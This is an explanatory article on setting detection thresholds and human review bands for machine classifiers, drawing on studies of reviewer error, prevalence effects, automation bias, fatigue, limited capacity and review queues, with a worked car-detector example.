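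A language model extracted the human ratings from complete written reviews, so no reviewer was asked about only some aspects. The same reviewers had also given the scores that the method was predicting. Because a reviewer has to read the paper before judging even one aspect, using 20 to 30% of the human ratings doesn't mean using 20 to 30% of the time. A team with a budget in minutes would need to time partial reviews before relying on the saving.

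### When the machine's uncertainty is enough

Ranking by uncertainty needs only the machine's scores, but ranking by the difference normally needs people's answers and the true answers for the same cases. Few datasets have both. Okati and colleagues chose their two datasets because they found hardly any other large public ones with several human labels per case. The true answers must also come from a source other than the reviewer being measured, such as a panel of experts or a later test. The estimates go out of date when reviewers leave or gain experience.

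Reviewers' error rates are also hard to estimate from small samples. If reviewers get 10 of 200 cases wrong, their true error rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9%. Splitting those 200 cases into ten kinds leaves 20 of each, far too few to tell a reliable reviewer from an unreliable one. If the difference between the reviewers' and the classifier's error rates is badly estimated, ranking cases by it can work worse than ranking them by the classifier's uncertainty alone.

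The simpler method is enough when reviewers are nearly always right, or when they are wrong about equally often across the cases they might review. A team can check this by using the pilot cases with known answers to compare reviewers' error rates on a few kinds of case that the software can recognise, such as day and night photographs. The simpler method is also enough when the budget covers almost every doubtful case, because the order of review then matters little.

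If those rates differ clearly, a team can give each kind its own review band without training another model. Suppose people checking the car detector's boxes are wrong 2% of the time in daylight and 20% at night, and the scores are calibrated for each condition. Suppose also that a review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of error by at least 0.10. In daylight, the machine's chance of error must then be at least 0.12, so people review boxes scored from 0.12 to 0.88. At night, it must be at least 0.30, so they review only boxes scored from 0.30 to 0.70. In delete-only review, the lower limits become the detection thresholds, 0.12 in daylight and 0.30 at night.

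## How the threshold changes the reviewers' own mistakes

The detection threshold can change how often reviewers make mistakes, because it determines what share of the cases they review are real positives and, if they also review unflagged cases, which ones they see without a warning. The separate bands for day and night don't account for this effect because they were based on fixed reviewer error rates.

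Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a human operator then checks the instruments. They modelled the monitor and operator as one system, in which each gets noisy, partly overlapping information about the same process. Designers usually choose the alarm setting that best balances the monitor's own detections and false alarms. In the model, that setting was not the best for the monitor and operator together, and the result depended heavily on how the operator responded to alarms.

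*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest smoke. It goes off so often that people start to ignore it, and they may end up missing more real fires than with a less sensitive alarm. People may also take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, or false alerts may distract them from real targets elsewhere.

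Gadala and colleagues tested two alert thresholds on 47 people, mostly students, who corrected spelling in four short texts. A simulated spell-checker highlighted suspicious words. The sensitive setting highlighted every misspelling along with many correct words, and the other setting highlighted fewer of both. The spell-checker made the same total number of errors at both settings, so on its own it was equally accurate at either one.

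On the easier texts, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the less sensitive one. On the harder texts, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both. The evidence is fairly weak, since only one of eight tests for a link between editors' ability and their best threshold was statistically significant. Editors were no more likely to prefer the setting that suited them, so asking reviewers which threshold they like is a poor way to choose one.

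### Rare cases are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured it among breast radiologists at a large hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with known answers, half showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one session, where half showed cancer.

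The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. All six readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. False alarms were more common in the session (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues think that when cancer is rare, readers stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting it. The two settings also differed in that everyone in the session knew it was a study. But you would expect people to try harder with patients they believe are real, which would have produced the opposite result.

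In the car example, 82% of flagged boxes contain a car at a threshold of 0.6, 68% at 0.4 and 53% at 0.2. All three shares are high compared with 1%, so the effect may be small. But if the detector flagged all 1,000 boxes, only 10% would contain a car. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorting images of blood cells missed 51% of the cancerous ones when these made up 10% of the images.

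The order of review could also matter. With a threshold of 0.2, a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores first sees 48 boxes, only 8 of which contain a car. Someone who gets used to deleting nearly everything may keep doing so further up the list. None of these studies used a list sorted by score, so this effect is worth checking for in a pilot.

### When people see only the flagged cases

The closest experiment to delete-only review comes from computer security, where software raises an alarm about suspicious network activity and an analyst decides whether to pass it on. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Layman and Roden gave 51 people 50 alarms each. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. No participant knew the rate or received feedback.

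The second group took longer, at 21.4 seconds per alarm instead of 15.6. They passed on 69% of real attacks on average, compared with 78% in the first group, but with so few people this difference could be chance.

The median precision of the analysts' decisions fell from 0.80 to 0.33, which Layman and Roden treat as a decline in performance. Most of that drop is due to the mix of real and false alarms. The reported averages imply that both groups correctly dismissed about three quarters of the false alarms, but the second group had 43 false alarms to judge and only 7 real ones, so its precision would have been lower even if its analysts were equally careful.

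The extra time is the more useful result for choosing a threshold, because a lower threshold adds cases to review and may also make each review slower.

### When people read everything

In breast screening, radiologists often read the whole mammogram while software marks suspicious areas. The threshold determines which areas the software marks, but radiologists can still find cancers it leaves unmarked.

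In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and two of the three discussed any that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later, they repeated the process with AI marks and scores. In the results, sensitivity is the share of cancers found and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

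| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The first two rows fit the prevalence effect, although the original radiologists also had earlier images and patient histories. Adding AI lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%, both in relative terms. Reading time fell by 38%, from 21 to 13 seconds. Practice could explain some of the reduction, since the AI session always came second.

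An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that seeing its decisions drew the readers towards the same balance of errors. With AI, they found 23 fewer cancers and wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women. F1 rose from 0.758 to 0.793, but if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false recall, the readers did worse with AI on this set of cases. (Ordinary screening has far more healthy women, so false recalls would count for more there.)

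The larger danger is a cancer that the AI doesn't mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 experienced British readers to judge 60 mammograms, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases it wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers could therefore reject many false marks, but they tended to follow the AI when it missed a cancer. Following a machine's mistakes in this way is called automation bias.

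Suppose someone checks whole street photographs with the car detector's boxes drawn on them. At a threshold of 0.4, 18 cars have no box. A reader who finds 71% of those cars finds about 13. If trusting the detector lowers that rate to 39%, the reader finds about 7 and so misses about 6 more. At a threshold of 0.2, only 10 cars have no box, and the same drop in attention means the reader misses about 3 more. The percentages come from mammograms and are only illustrative, but the example shows why automation bias favours a lower threshold.

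However, readers take longer on cases with more marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news site's report on the full study, published in July 2026, gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The researchers recommend thresholds that miss fewer cancers without adding marks. Lowering an existing detector's threshold can't do both, so meeting this recommendation would require a better detector.

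AI marks can still help overall. A Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), describes a study in which the marks improved radiologists' accuracy. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that general radiologists found significantly more cancers with AI. These results are compatible with the fall to 39%, because Taib and colleagues deliberately made AI-missed cancers almost a quarter of their test set. In ordinary use, the cancers that AI helps readers find may outnumber those it leads them to overlook.

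The evidence on missing marks doesn't apply to delete-only review. Reviewers there never see unflagged cases, so a missing flag can't make them less careful. Similarly, an experiment on dismissing false alarms can't show how carefully people search the unmarked parts of an image.

### Setting the review band from what people actually do

These effects vary in size and even direction between tasks, so measuring them is safer than assuming them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured them for fact-checking. Its 1,501 participants, who could look things up online, saw short statements with an AI's calibrated probability that each was true. The study measured how often they judged correctly at each probability.

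When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it. People and the AI were equally accurate at probabilities of 0.33 and 0.69. The best policy was therefore band review, with people reviewing only the cases between those two probabilities.

A second experiment tested this policy against several others. The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody reviewed.

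| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide within the band and see the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| People decide within a slightly narrower band, without seeing it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

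Showing people the AI's probability within the band made almost no difference to accuracy. A team worried about automation bias could therefore hide the probability if a pilot on its own task gives a similar result.

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this only slightly reduced accuracy. The larger problem was that people trusted their own information too much and overruled the AI when they shouldn't have. The radiologists in Taib's study made the opposite mistake and followed the AI when it was wrong.

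The limits of 0.33 and 0.69 apply when there is enough human time to review every statement between them. If there is less time, people should review the statements where they improve on the AI the most. An error rate measured on all cases would understate reviewers' mistakes in the narrower band, where statements are harder than average. People deciding everything without AI were right 68.9% of the time, but the accuracy predicted from the first experiment was only about 64% for statements in that band.

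### Fatigue

Reviewers' error rates can also change during a session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study in which radiologists went from finding 78% of cancers to finding 66% over 100 mammograms.

Zhang and colleagues built a system called FALCON that accounts for this. They assumed that a person improves briefly while warming up, then gets worse, slowly at first and then faster, before levelling off. FALCON uses the image and the number of cases the person has already handled to decide whether to send each case to the person or the machine. The researchers trained it by trial and error in simulation, penalizing it for giving the person more or less than the planned share of the work.

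FALCON was more accurate than four methods that ignore fatigue, and its lead grew as the simulated person tired faster. Averaged over every possible split of the work, its accuracy was 79.6% when the person hardly tired, compared with 78.8% for the best alternative. With normal fatigue, the scores were 76.9% and 73.1%, and with rapid fatigue 72.4% and 67.4%.

The simulation involved no real reviewers and treated every case as equally tiring. This is a significant limitation for band review, which sends people the hard cases. A team can still plan for fatigue by splitting the work. If errors rise as a session goes on, two people doing 60 reviews each will probably make fewer mistakes than one person doing 120.

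### When more review lowers F1

Suppose the reviewers in the car example now remove every false box they check but also wrongly delete 10% of the real cars. As before, they start with the lowest-scoring flagged box.

| Threshold | F1 with no review | Best F1, and reviews needed | F1 after 120 reviews, or all flagged boxes if fewer | The same with perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.645 | 0.645 (none) | 0.621 | 0.667 |
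| 0.6 | 0.757 | 0.786 (30) | 0.773 | 0.824 |
| 0.4 | 0.742 | 0.857 (66) | 0.849 | 0.901 |
| 0.2 | 0.669 | 0.901 (114) | 0.900 | 0.926 |

At a threshold of 0.4, F1 reaches 0.857 after 66 reviews, then falls to 0.849 by the 120th, which uses up the budget. The last 54 reviews are all of boxes scored 0.8 or higher, where 50 of the 55 boxes contain a car. Reviewing all 55 would remove the 5 false boxes, but reviewers would also mistakenly delete 5 that contain cars.

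Deleting a real car lowers F1 more than removing a false box raises it. As in the earlier formulas for the value of a review, the gain from removing a false box is proportional to the current F1, *F*, and the loss from deleting a real car is proportional to 2 − *F*. At an F1 of 0.857, the loss is a third larger than the gain.

Reviewers should therefore stop when the harm they can expect from deleting real cases exceeds the benefit they can expect from removing false ones. Until then, review is worthwhile as long as

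false boxes per car > share of cars wrongly deleted × (2 − *F*) / *F*.

With these reviewers and an F1 of 0.857, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 1.33, or about 0.13. The boxes scored 0.6 to 0.8 include 0.5 false boxes per car, so they are worth reviewing. Those above 0.8 include only 0.1, so review should stop there. (If reviewers also leave some false boxes in, multiply the left-hand side by the share they do remove.)

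The top row would be worth reviewing only if reviewers wrongly deleted fewer than about 7.5% of the cars. Fatigue makes an error rate that low less likely, because reviewers who work upwards reach these boxes last.

The 54 reviews are still useful at a threshold of 0.2, where reviewers can use most of them on the 48 boxes scored 0.2 to 0.4, which include 8 cars. F1 after 120 reviews is then about 0.900. Reviewers' mistakes also mean that 0.2 overtakes 0.4 sooner, at 81 reviews if reviewers stop when they should, compared with 91 if they are perfect.

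This comparison assumes that reviewers are equally accurate and fast at both thresholds. If the lower share of cars made them less careful, a threshold of 0.2 would still be better unless they wrongly deleted more than 28% of the cars they checked. If each review also took 37% longer, as in the computer security experiment, reviewers would finish only 87 reviews in the time allowed for 120, and that 28% limit would fall to about 20%. Lowering the share of cars from 68% to 53% probably wouldn't have such a large effect, but a pilot would show whether it does.

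### What it costs to measure and reduce the errors

A pilot should use the same threshold, review order, screen and session length as the real work. Measuring a wrong-deletion rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 real cars. At a threshold of 0.2, that means reviewing about 263 boxes, which takes 54 minutes at 10 seconds per car and 15 seconds per false box. If the detector flagged everything, reviewers would have to check 1,400 boxes to see as many cars. Someone also has to determine the right answers independently.

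The results can become outdated when the software changes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced readers may not notice when an update changes how well an AI system works. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on cases that represent its own patients.

A team can also plant known cases among the reviewers' ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. This measures how reviewers perform when they don't know which cases are tests, but it takes effort to set up. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, numbers and histories for the patients and keep the test cases out of the official reports. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes a similar method for computer security, in which synthetic attacks are planted to compare analysts' accuracy under two alert settings, one of which produces fewer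 irrelevant alerts. A team could compare two detection thresholds in the same way.

Planted cases use up reviews too. If 6 of the 120 reviews in the car example are planted, 114 remain, which is the number after which reviewers should stop at a threshold of 0.2. If 12 are planted, F1 falls to about 0.893.

Known cases can reduce mistakes as well as measure them. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Workers also saw known cases and received feedback on them. They missed fewer of the unlabelled cancerous cells when half of the known cases were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then correcting for the workers' tendency to guess too low, also helped. In delete-only review, making people readier to say yes may leave more false cases in the output.

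Second reads use more of the review budget than any other remedy, and their benefit depends on how the team combines the answers. In the students' data that Epping and colleagues analysed, people missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of cells were cancerous, and majority voting made this worse. If most people are wrong about a case, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Requiring two people to agree before deleting a case avoids this problem, because a second person can only prevent a deletion.

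For the car detector, that rule would cut wrong deletions from 10% to 1% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Only boxes that the first reviewer wants to delete need a second look. But at a threshold of 0.4, checking the 66 lowest-scoring boxes would use about 37 of the 120 reviews on second looks, and F1 after all 120 would be about 0.880, compared with 0.900 when all 120 are single reviews at a threshold of 0.2. Second looks make more sense when a wrong deletion is much worse than a false box, or when lowering the threshold would add few real cases.

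## When reviewing capacity is scarce or changes over time

When staff are few, the threshold is commonly set to flag only as many cases as they can handle. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of software that prompts end-of-life care, based its risk threshold on the share of patients who should trigger an alert, using that share as a measure of the resources needed.

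Staff are best used by filling their time with the highest-scoring cases if a flag has no effect until someone acts on it, only flagged cases take up staff time, and the workload is steady.

In delete-only review, the first condition fails because flagged cases stay in the output even if nobody checks them. With 30 reviews for the 1,000 boxes in the car example, the rule would flag only the top 30 boxes, and F1 would be about 0.43. A threshold of 0.4 flags 121 boxes and, also with 30 reviews, gives an F1 of 0.816.

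### When unflagged cases take up capacity

The second condition often fails in hospitals, universities and public services. For example, a clinic may send high-risk patients a letter inviting them for screening. Some ignore the letter, while other patients book an appointment without one. If there are too few appointments, the invited patients who respond compete for them with the patients who book on their own.

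Carri Chan, Yi Han, Hannah Li and Benjamin Ranard analyse this problem in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. In their main example, 100 people have scores that are accurate probabilities, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person asks for the service with probability 0.1 without an alert and 0.6 with one. If more people ask than there are slots, a random selection of them get the slots, roughly as in first-come, first-served booking.

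Ten people ask if nobody is flagged, and every two people flagged add one more request on average. The number of true cases served, calculated from these assumptions, is:

| Share flagged | Requests | True cases per slot used | With 10 slots | With 20 slots | With 40 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
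| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 slots, flagging the top 40% leaves 10 slots idle. Flagging the top 60% fills them all and serves five more true cases.

With 10 slots, unprompted requests alone fill capacity, so the common rule would flag nobody. But the people who ask unprompted are a random mix, and only half of them are true cases. Flagging the top 30% produces 15 more requests than there are slots, yet it raises the number of true cases served from 5.0 to 7.1 because more of the people asking have high scores. Flagging even more people adds lower-scoring ones, who start to take slots from those with higher scores.

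In this example, idle capacity loses more true cases than crowding out does. A team that always flagged the top 40% would lose five of 26 true cases with 40 slots, but only 0.1 of 7.1 with 10 slots.

### The lower of two thresholds

Two thresholds matter here. The first, the capacity-matching threshold, produces just enough requests to fill the slots. The share of people to flag is

(slots per person − rate of unprompted requests) / increase in the rate from an alert.

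With 40 slots for 100 people, this is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.5, or 60%.

The second threshold gives the most true cases per slot. Flagging one more person adds requests at that person's score, which raises the average score among those asking only if that person's score is above the average. The best threshold therefore equals the average score it produces among those asking. In the example, both are 0.71, which means flagging the top 29% (Chan and colleagues round this to 30%).

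Chan and colleagues proved that a team does best by lowering the threshold until the slots are full, then lowering it further only while the next person scores above the average of those being served. If nobody asks for a slot without an alert, the common rule of stopping once the slots are full is right.

The proof assumes the number of requests always equals its average, which is a good approximation for large systems. But with 100 people and 40 slots, chance would leave between one and two slots empty on a typical day, even at the best threshold.

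If staff serve the people with the highest scores first, low-scoring requests no longer take slots from high-scoring ones, and the threshold can be much lower. The order of service matters most when capacity is very scarce. With 10 slots, serving the highest scorers first raises the number of true cases served from 7.1 to about 9.2, and flagging everyone does as well as flagging the top 30%. With 40 slots, flagging everyone and serving the highest scorers first raises the number only from 26.0 to 26.7.

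Many services fall between these extremes, giving some slots to the highest scorers and the rest to whoever asks first. Chan and colleagues simulated such mixtures and found that the lower-of-two rule gave a threshold close to the best one for most of them. If letters or phone calls are also limited, the team should flag no more people than it can contact.

### A simulation of sepsis warnings

Chan and colleagues also simulated a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 85,160 hospital stays in New York. In each run, a physician assistant was responsible for 200 patients and could check between 10 and 100 of them in a shift. An alert raised a patient's chance of being checked from 0.1 to 0.6. The simulation counted how many of the patients who developed sepsis within eight hours were checked.

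They compared the best threshold with two fixed ones, which flagged the top 20% and the top 40% of patients. The fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit. If every available check is already in use, the assistant would need time for about 67% more checks to make up a 40% loss.

The choice of model also depended on capacity. AUC, a common measure for comparing models, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A widely used commercial model had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained had one of 0.806. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model found 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8% more.

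AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, including many that the hospital would never use. When checks were this scarce, the best thresholds flagged only a small share of patients, and in that range the second model caught more true cases. Chan and colleagues propose a measure called operational AUC, which takes a model's result at the best threshold for each capacity a service expects to have, then averages those results. For those low capacities, operational AUC was 0.39 for the second model and 0.34 for the commercial one.

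The records are real, but the rates of 0.1 and 0.6 are estimates made with a clinician's help, and the size of the loss depends on them. The simulation also gives every patient the same chance of an unprompted check. In a real ward, nurses are more likely to request one for a patient who looks ill, which would make unprompted checks more useful and crowding out less harmful. On the other hand, the assistant may prioritize patients already being treated, leaving less time for new alerts.

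### Net benefit when beds run out

Counting true cases served ignores the harm done to people who get a service they don't need. Net benefit, a standard measure in medicine, subtracts that harm:

net benefit = (TP − *w* × FP) / number of patients,

where *w* is the harm of one false positive relative to the benefit of one true positive. By the cost rule, a risk threshold of 0.2 gives a *w* of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, so four false positives cancel out one true positive.

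This formula assumes that everyone above the threshold can have the treatment. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use the term "realized net benefit" for what is achievable when resources are limited. Their example is a hypothetical model for admitting patients to an intensive care unit with only three free beds. With a fixed limit like this, the calculation is

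realised net benefit = (TP who get a bed − *w* × FP who get a bed) / number of patients.

Suppose seven patients are above the threshold of 0.2, with risks of 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.3, but there are only three beds. Before dividing by the number of patients, treating all seven would have an expected net benefit of 3.5. Giving the beds to the three patients at highest risk has a net benefit of 2.25, while giving them to the first three to arrive has an average net benefit of 1.5.

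Singh and colleagues also consider converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive does more harm because it takes a bed away from surgery. Suppose a false positive in a converted bed cancels the benefit of one true positive. The patient with a risk of 0.9 is the least likely to be a false positive, so this patient should get the converted bed, and the next three should get the ordinary beds. The net benefit rises from 2.25 to about 2.68.

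A hospital can calculate this before it starts using a model. If most of the benefit disappears once the calculation includes the number of beds, adding beds may help more than improving the model or changing the threshold.

### Why a fixed threshold builds a backlog

The common rule's third condition, a steady workload, rarely holds for long. Suppose the person who reviews the car detector's boxes has 300 minutes a day for it, and the number of boxes varies during the week. At a threshold of 0.4, every 10,000 boxes create 234 minutes of work. Any boxes left unreviewed wait until the next day.

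| Day | Boxes | New work (minutes) | Backlog at end of day (minutes) | Unused time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16,000 | 375 | 75 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 12,000 | 281 | 56 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 10,000 | 234 | 0 | 10 |
| Thursday | 7,000 | 164 | 0 | 136 |
| Friday | 5,000 | 117 | 0 | 183 |

The week's work takes only 78% of the reviewer's available time, but some boxes still wait overnight on Monday and Tuesday, and the reviewer has more than five hours to spare later in the week. A higher threshold would shorten Monday's queue but leave the reviewer with even more unused time on Friday.

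A review backlog is serious only if waiting does harm, as it does on a social media platform, where a harmful post stays visible while it waits for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that platforms typically use fixed thresholds to choose posts for review, although the numbers of posts and reviewers fluctuate.

They show the problem with a simple case in which all posts look equally doubtful. One post arrives each period, and the reviewers can finish one every two periods on average. A fixed threshold must send either all the posts to review or none. If it sends none, the reviewers sit idle. If it sends all of them, the queue grows until hardly anyone is still looking at the posts by the time they are reviewed. It is better to send about half, which requires a rule that accounts for the queue.

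### Raising the bar as the queue grows

Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review if

β × expected harm per period without review × number of periods the post will be viewed

is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. The constant β sets how much delay the platform will accept. In their analysis, it is 1 divided by the square root of (number of types of post × longest viewing time).

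Suppose there are four types of post, people view each post for 400 periods, and every wrong decision does one unit of harm per period. Then β is 1/40. If the machine has a 50% chance of being wrong about a post, the rule sends it to review when five or fewer similar posts are waiting. If the chance is 10%, the rule sends it when at most one is waiting.

Under this rule, the excess loss compared with an ideal use of the reviewers grows with the square root of the viewing time. With a fixed threshold, it can grow in direct proportion. If people view posts for four times as long, the excess loss may therefore double under the queue-based rule and quadruple under the fixed one. The queue-based rule also did better in Lykouris and Weng's simulations, which assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

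Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, more directly calculate the penalty for joining a queue. In their setup, a language model answers questions or passes them to experts, who are always right. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for sending a question to an expert, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round.

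Clearing a queue of *b* questions then has an expected waiting cost of

0.03 × *b*(*b* + 1) / (2 × 0.35).

This is 0.86 for four questions and 3.09 for eight. The cost more than triples when the queue doubles because there are more questions and each waits longer on average.

For the last question before the system closes, these figures give the following minimum chance of error for expert review to be worthwhile:

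| Questions already waiting | Minimum chance that the machine is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 7 | 91% |

Earlier in the day, the minimum can be higher, because an extra question may also delay questions that haven't arrived yet. Saketos and colleagues proved that the minimum never falls as the queue gets longer.

They tested their method on mathematics and medical questions, using small language models and a simulated queue. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow. When experts could answer every question before the next one arrived, no queue formed, so tracking it had no advantage.

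The researchers measured the machine's confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and scoring how much they agreed. On the medical questions, this score was almost useless as a probability. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models in the main tests were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A method that treated the scores as true probabilities had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best method that learned from the experts' answers. A queue-based threshold therefore needs calibrated scores as much as a fixed one does.

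### Keeping some reviews for learning

A rule that always sends reviewers to the longest queue can leave one kind of case with no reviews. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform with text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The system starts with no labelled videos. Reviewers work on the longer queue, which is for text, so they almost certainly never reach a video. Without evidence that the videos are harmful, the system leaves them all up.

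Their solution sends a post to the front of the queue when the system is too unsure whether posts of its type are usually harmful, but allows only one such post to wait at a time. Teams can get the same protection by continuing to label their random sample on busy days instead of using that time to clear the queue.

### Making a budget last

Some teams have a fixed number of reviews for a day or a month and must decide whether to review each case as it arrives. A review used now won't be available for a more doubtful case later. The bar for review should therefore be high when many cases are still to come and fall as the period runs out.

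Suppose the machine's chance of error varies evenly between 0 and 50% from case to case, and reviewers are always right. Working backwards from the last case gives the minimum chance of error that justifies a review:

| Cases still to come after this one | One review left | Two reviews left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 39% |
| 5 | 39% | 32% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

For example, with one review left and one more case to come, saving the review is worth 25%, the next case's average chance of error. The reviewer should therefore look at the current case only if its chance of error is higher. An unused review is worth nothing after the last case.

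As in the fixed-budget problem, the team reviews a case only if the expected benefit exceeds a minimum, but that minimum now changes as cases arrive. A team that fixes it at the start of the month will run out of reviews early if the month is busy and have some left over if it is quiet. If cases can wait until the end of the day, the team can avoid guessing the minimum by ranking the day's cases and reviewing those with the highest expected benefit.

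### A rule for a team whose load varies

Many teams don't need to solve these equations every day. They can run the threshold search from the earlier section once for several levels of workload and keep the results in a table. For the car detector, with 300 minutes of review starting from the lowest-scoring flagged box, the best of the three thresholds is:

| Boxes that day | Threshold |
|---|---|
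| Up to about 13,700 | 0.2 |
| About 13,700 to 70,000 | 0.4 |
| More than about 70,000 | 0.6 |

(On a day with fewer than about 1,300 boxes, it would be worth flagging every box and checking nearly all of them.)

The limits fall in proportion to the minutes available. If a reviewer is away for part of the day and only 240 minutes are left, the team should switch from 0.2 to 0.4 at about 11,000 boxes. Before using the table, the team subtracts the time needed for any work left over from the day before. When boxes arrive throughout the day, the team can start with a forecast and check at midday whether the remaining minutes still match the expected number of boxes.

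Suppose the team follows this table for the week described above and releases its results every evening, even if the reviewer hasn't checked every box. It would use a threshold of 0.4 on Monday and 0.2 on the other days, and F1 for the whole week would be 0.921. Using 0.4 every day would give 0.897, and using 0.2 would give 0.913, so most of the improvement over 0.4 comes from choosing a better fixed threshold. If the load varies this moderately, a team that finds daily changes confusing can use one threshold all week and lose little.

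Changing the threshold matters more when cases cannot leave the queue without a review, because a busy day delays the cases that arrive after it. The team should then decide how long a case may wait and convert that into a maximum queue length. If the limit is one day and the reviewer has 300 minutes a day, the queue should never hold more than 300 minutes of work. As the queue approaches that limit, the team narrows the review band from both ends so that only the most doubtful cases join the queue. The team widens the band again when the queue shortens.

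Moving planned hours from quiet days to busy ones is more reliable than lengthening sessions on busy days, since reviewers tend to make more mistakes as they tire. In the example week, moving 75 minutes from Friday to Monday would clear Monday's backlog at a threshold of 0.4, provided a second person did the extra work.

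## Testing a threshold at a fixed review budget

A team calculates the thresholds in its table for busy and quiet days from one labelled sample. To find out whether they work, it needs to test them on cases it didn't use to choose them. It also needs to compare the results with what reviewers would have achieved by spending the same time in other ways.

### The test and its baselines

1. Write down the measure of success, the budgets and the review method before looking at any results.
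2. Label a random sample of ordinary cases and split it into a choosing set and a test set. Keep related cases together, so that all the boxes from one photograph are in the same set.
3. Run the threshold search on the choosing set and keep the best threshold for each budget.
4. Apply those thresholds to the test set without changing them, and have people review the cases until the time runs out.
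5. Calculate the final accuracy at each budget and plot the accuracy-budget curve.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each baseline, with the same human time.

Running every method with real reviewers is expensive, and reviewers may remember cases they have already seen. It is cheaper to have people decide each test case once, record their answers and times, and replay the records for every threshold. But a replay can't show how a different threshold would change the reviewers' speed or care, so the team should run its final choice live at least once, alongside the threshold it would replace.

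Four baselines are worth including. For the car detector with 120 reviews and perfect reviewers, they give:

| Method | Threshold | Final F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.6 | 0.757 |
| People alone, for the same number of reviews | None | 0.214 |
| Machine-only threshold plus review | 0.6 | 0.824 |
| Review in random order | 0.4 | 0.900 |
| Joint threshold, lowest scores first | 0.2 | 0.926 |

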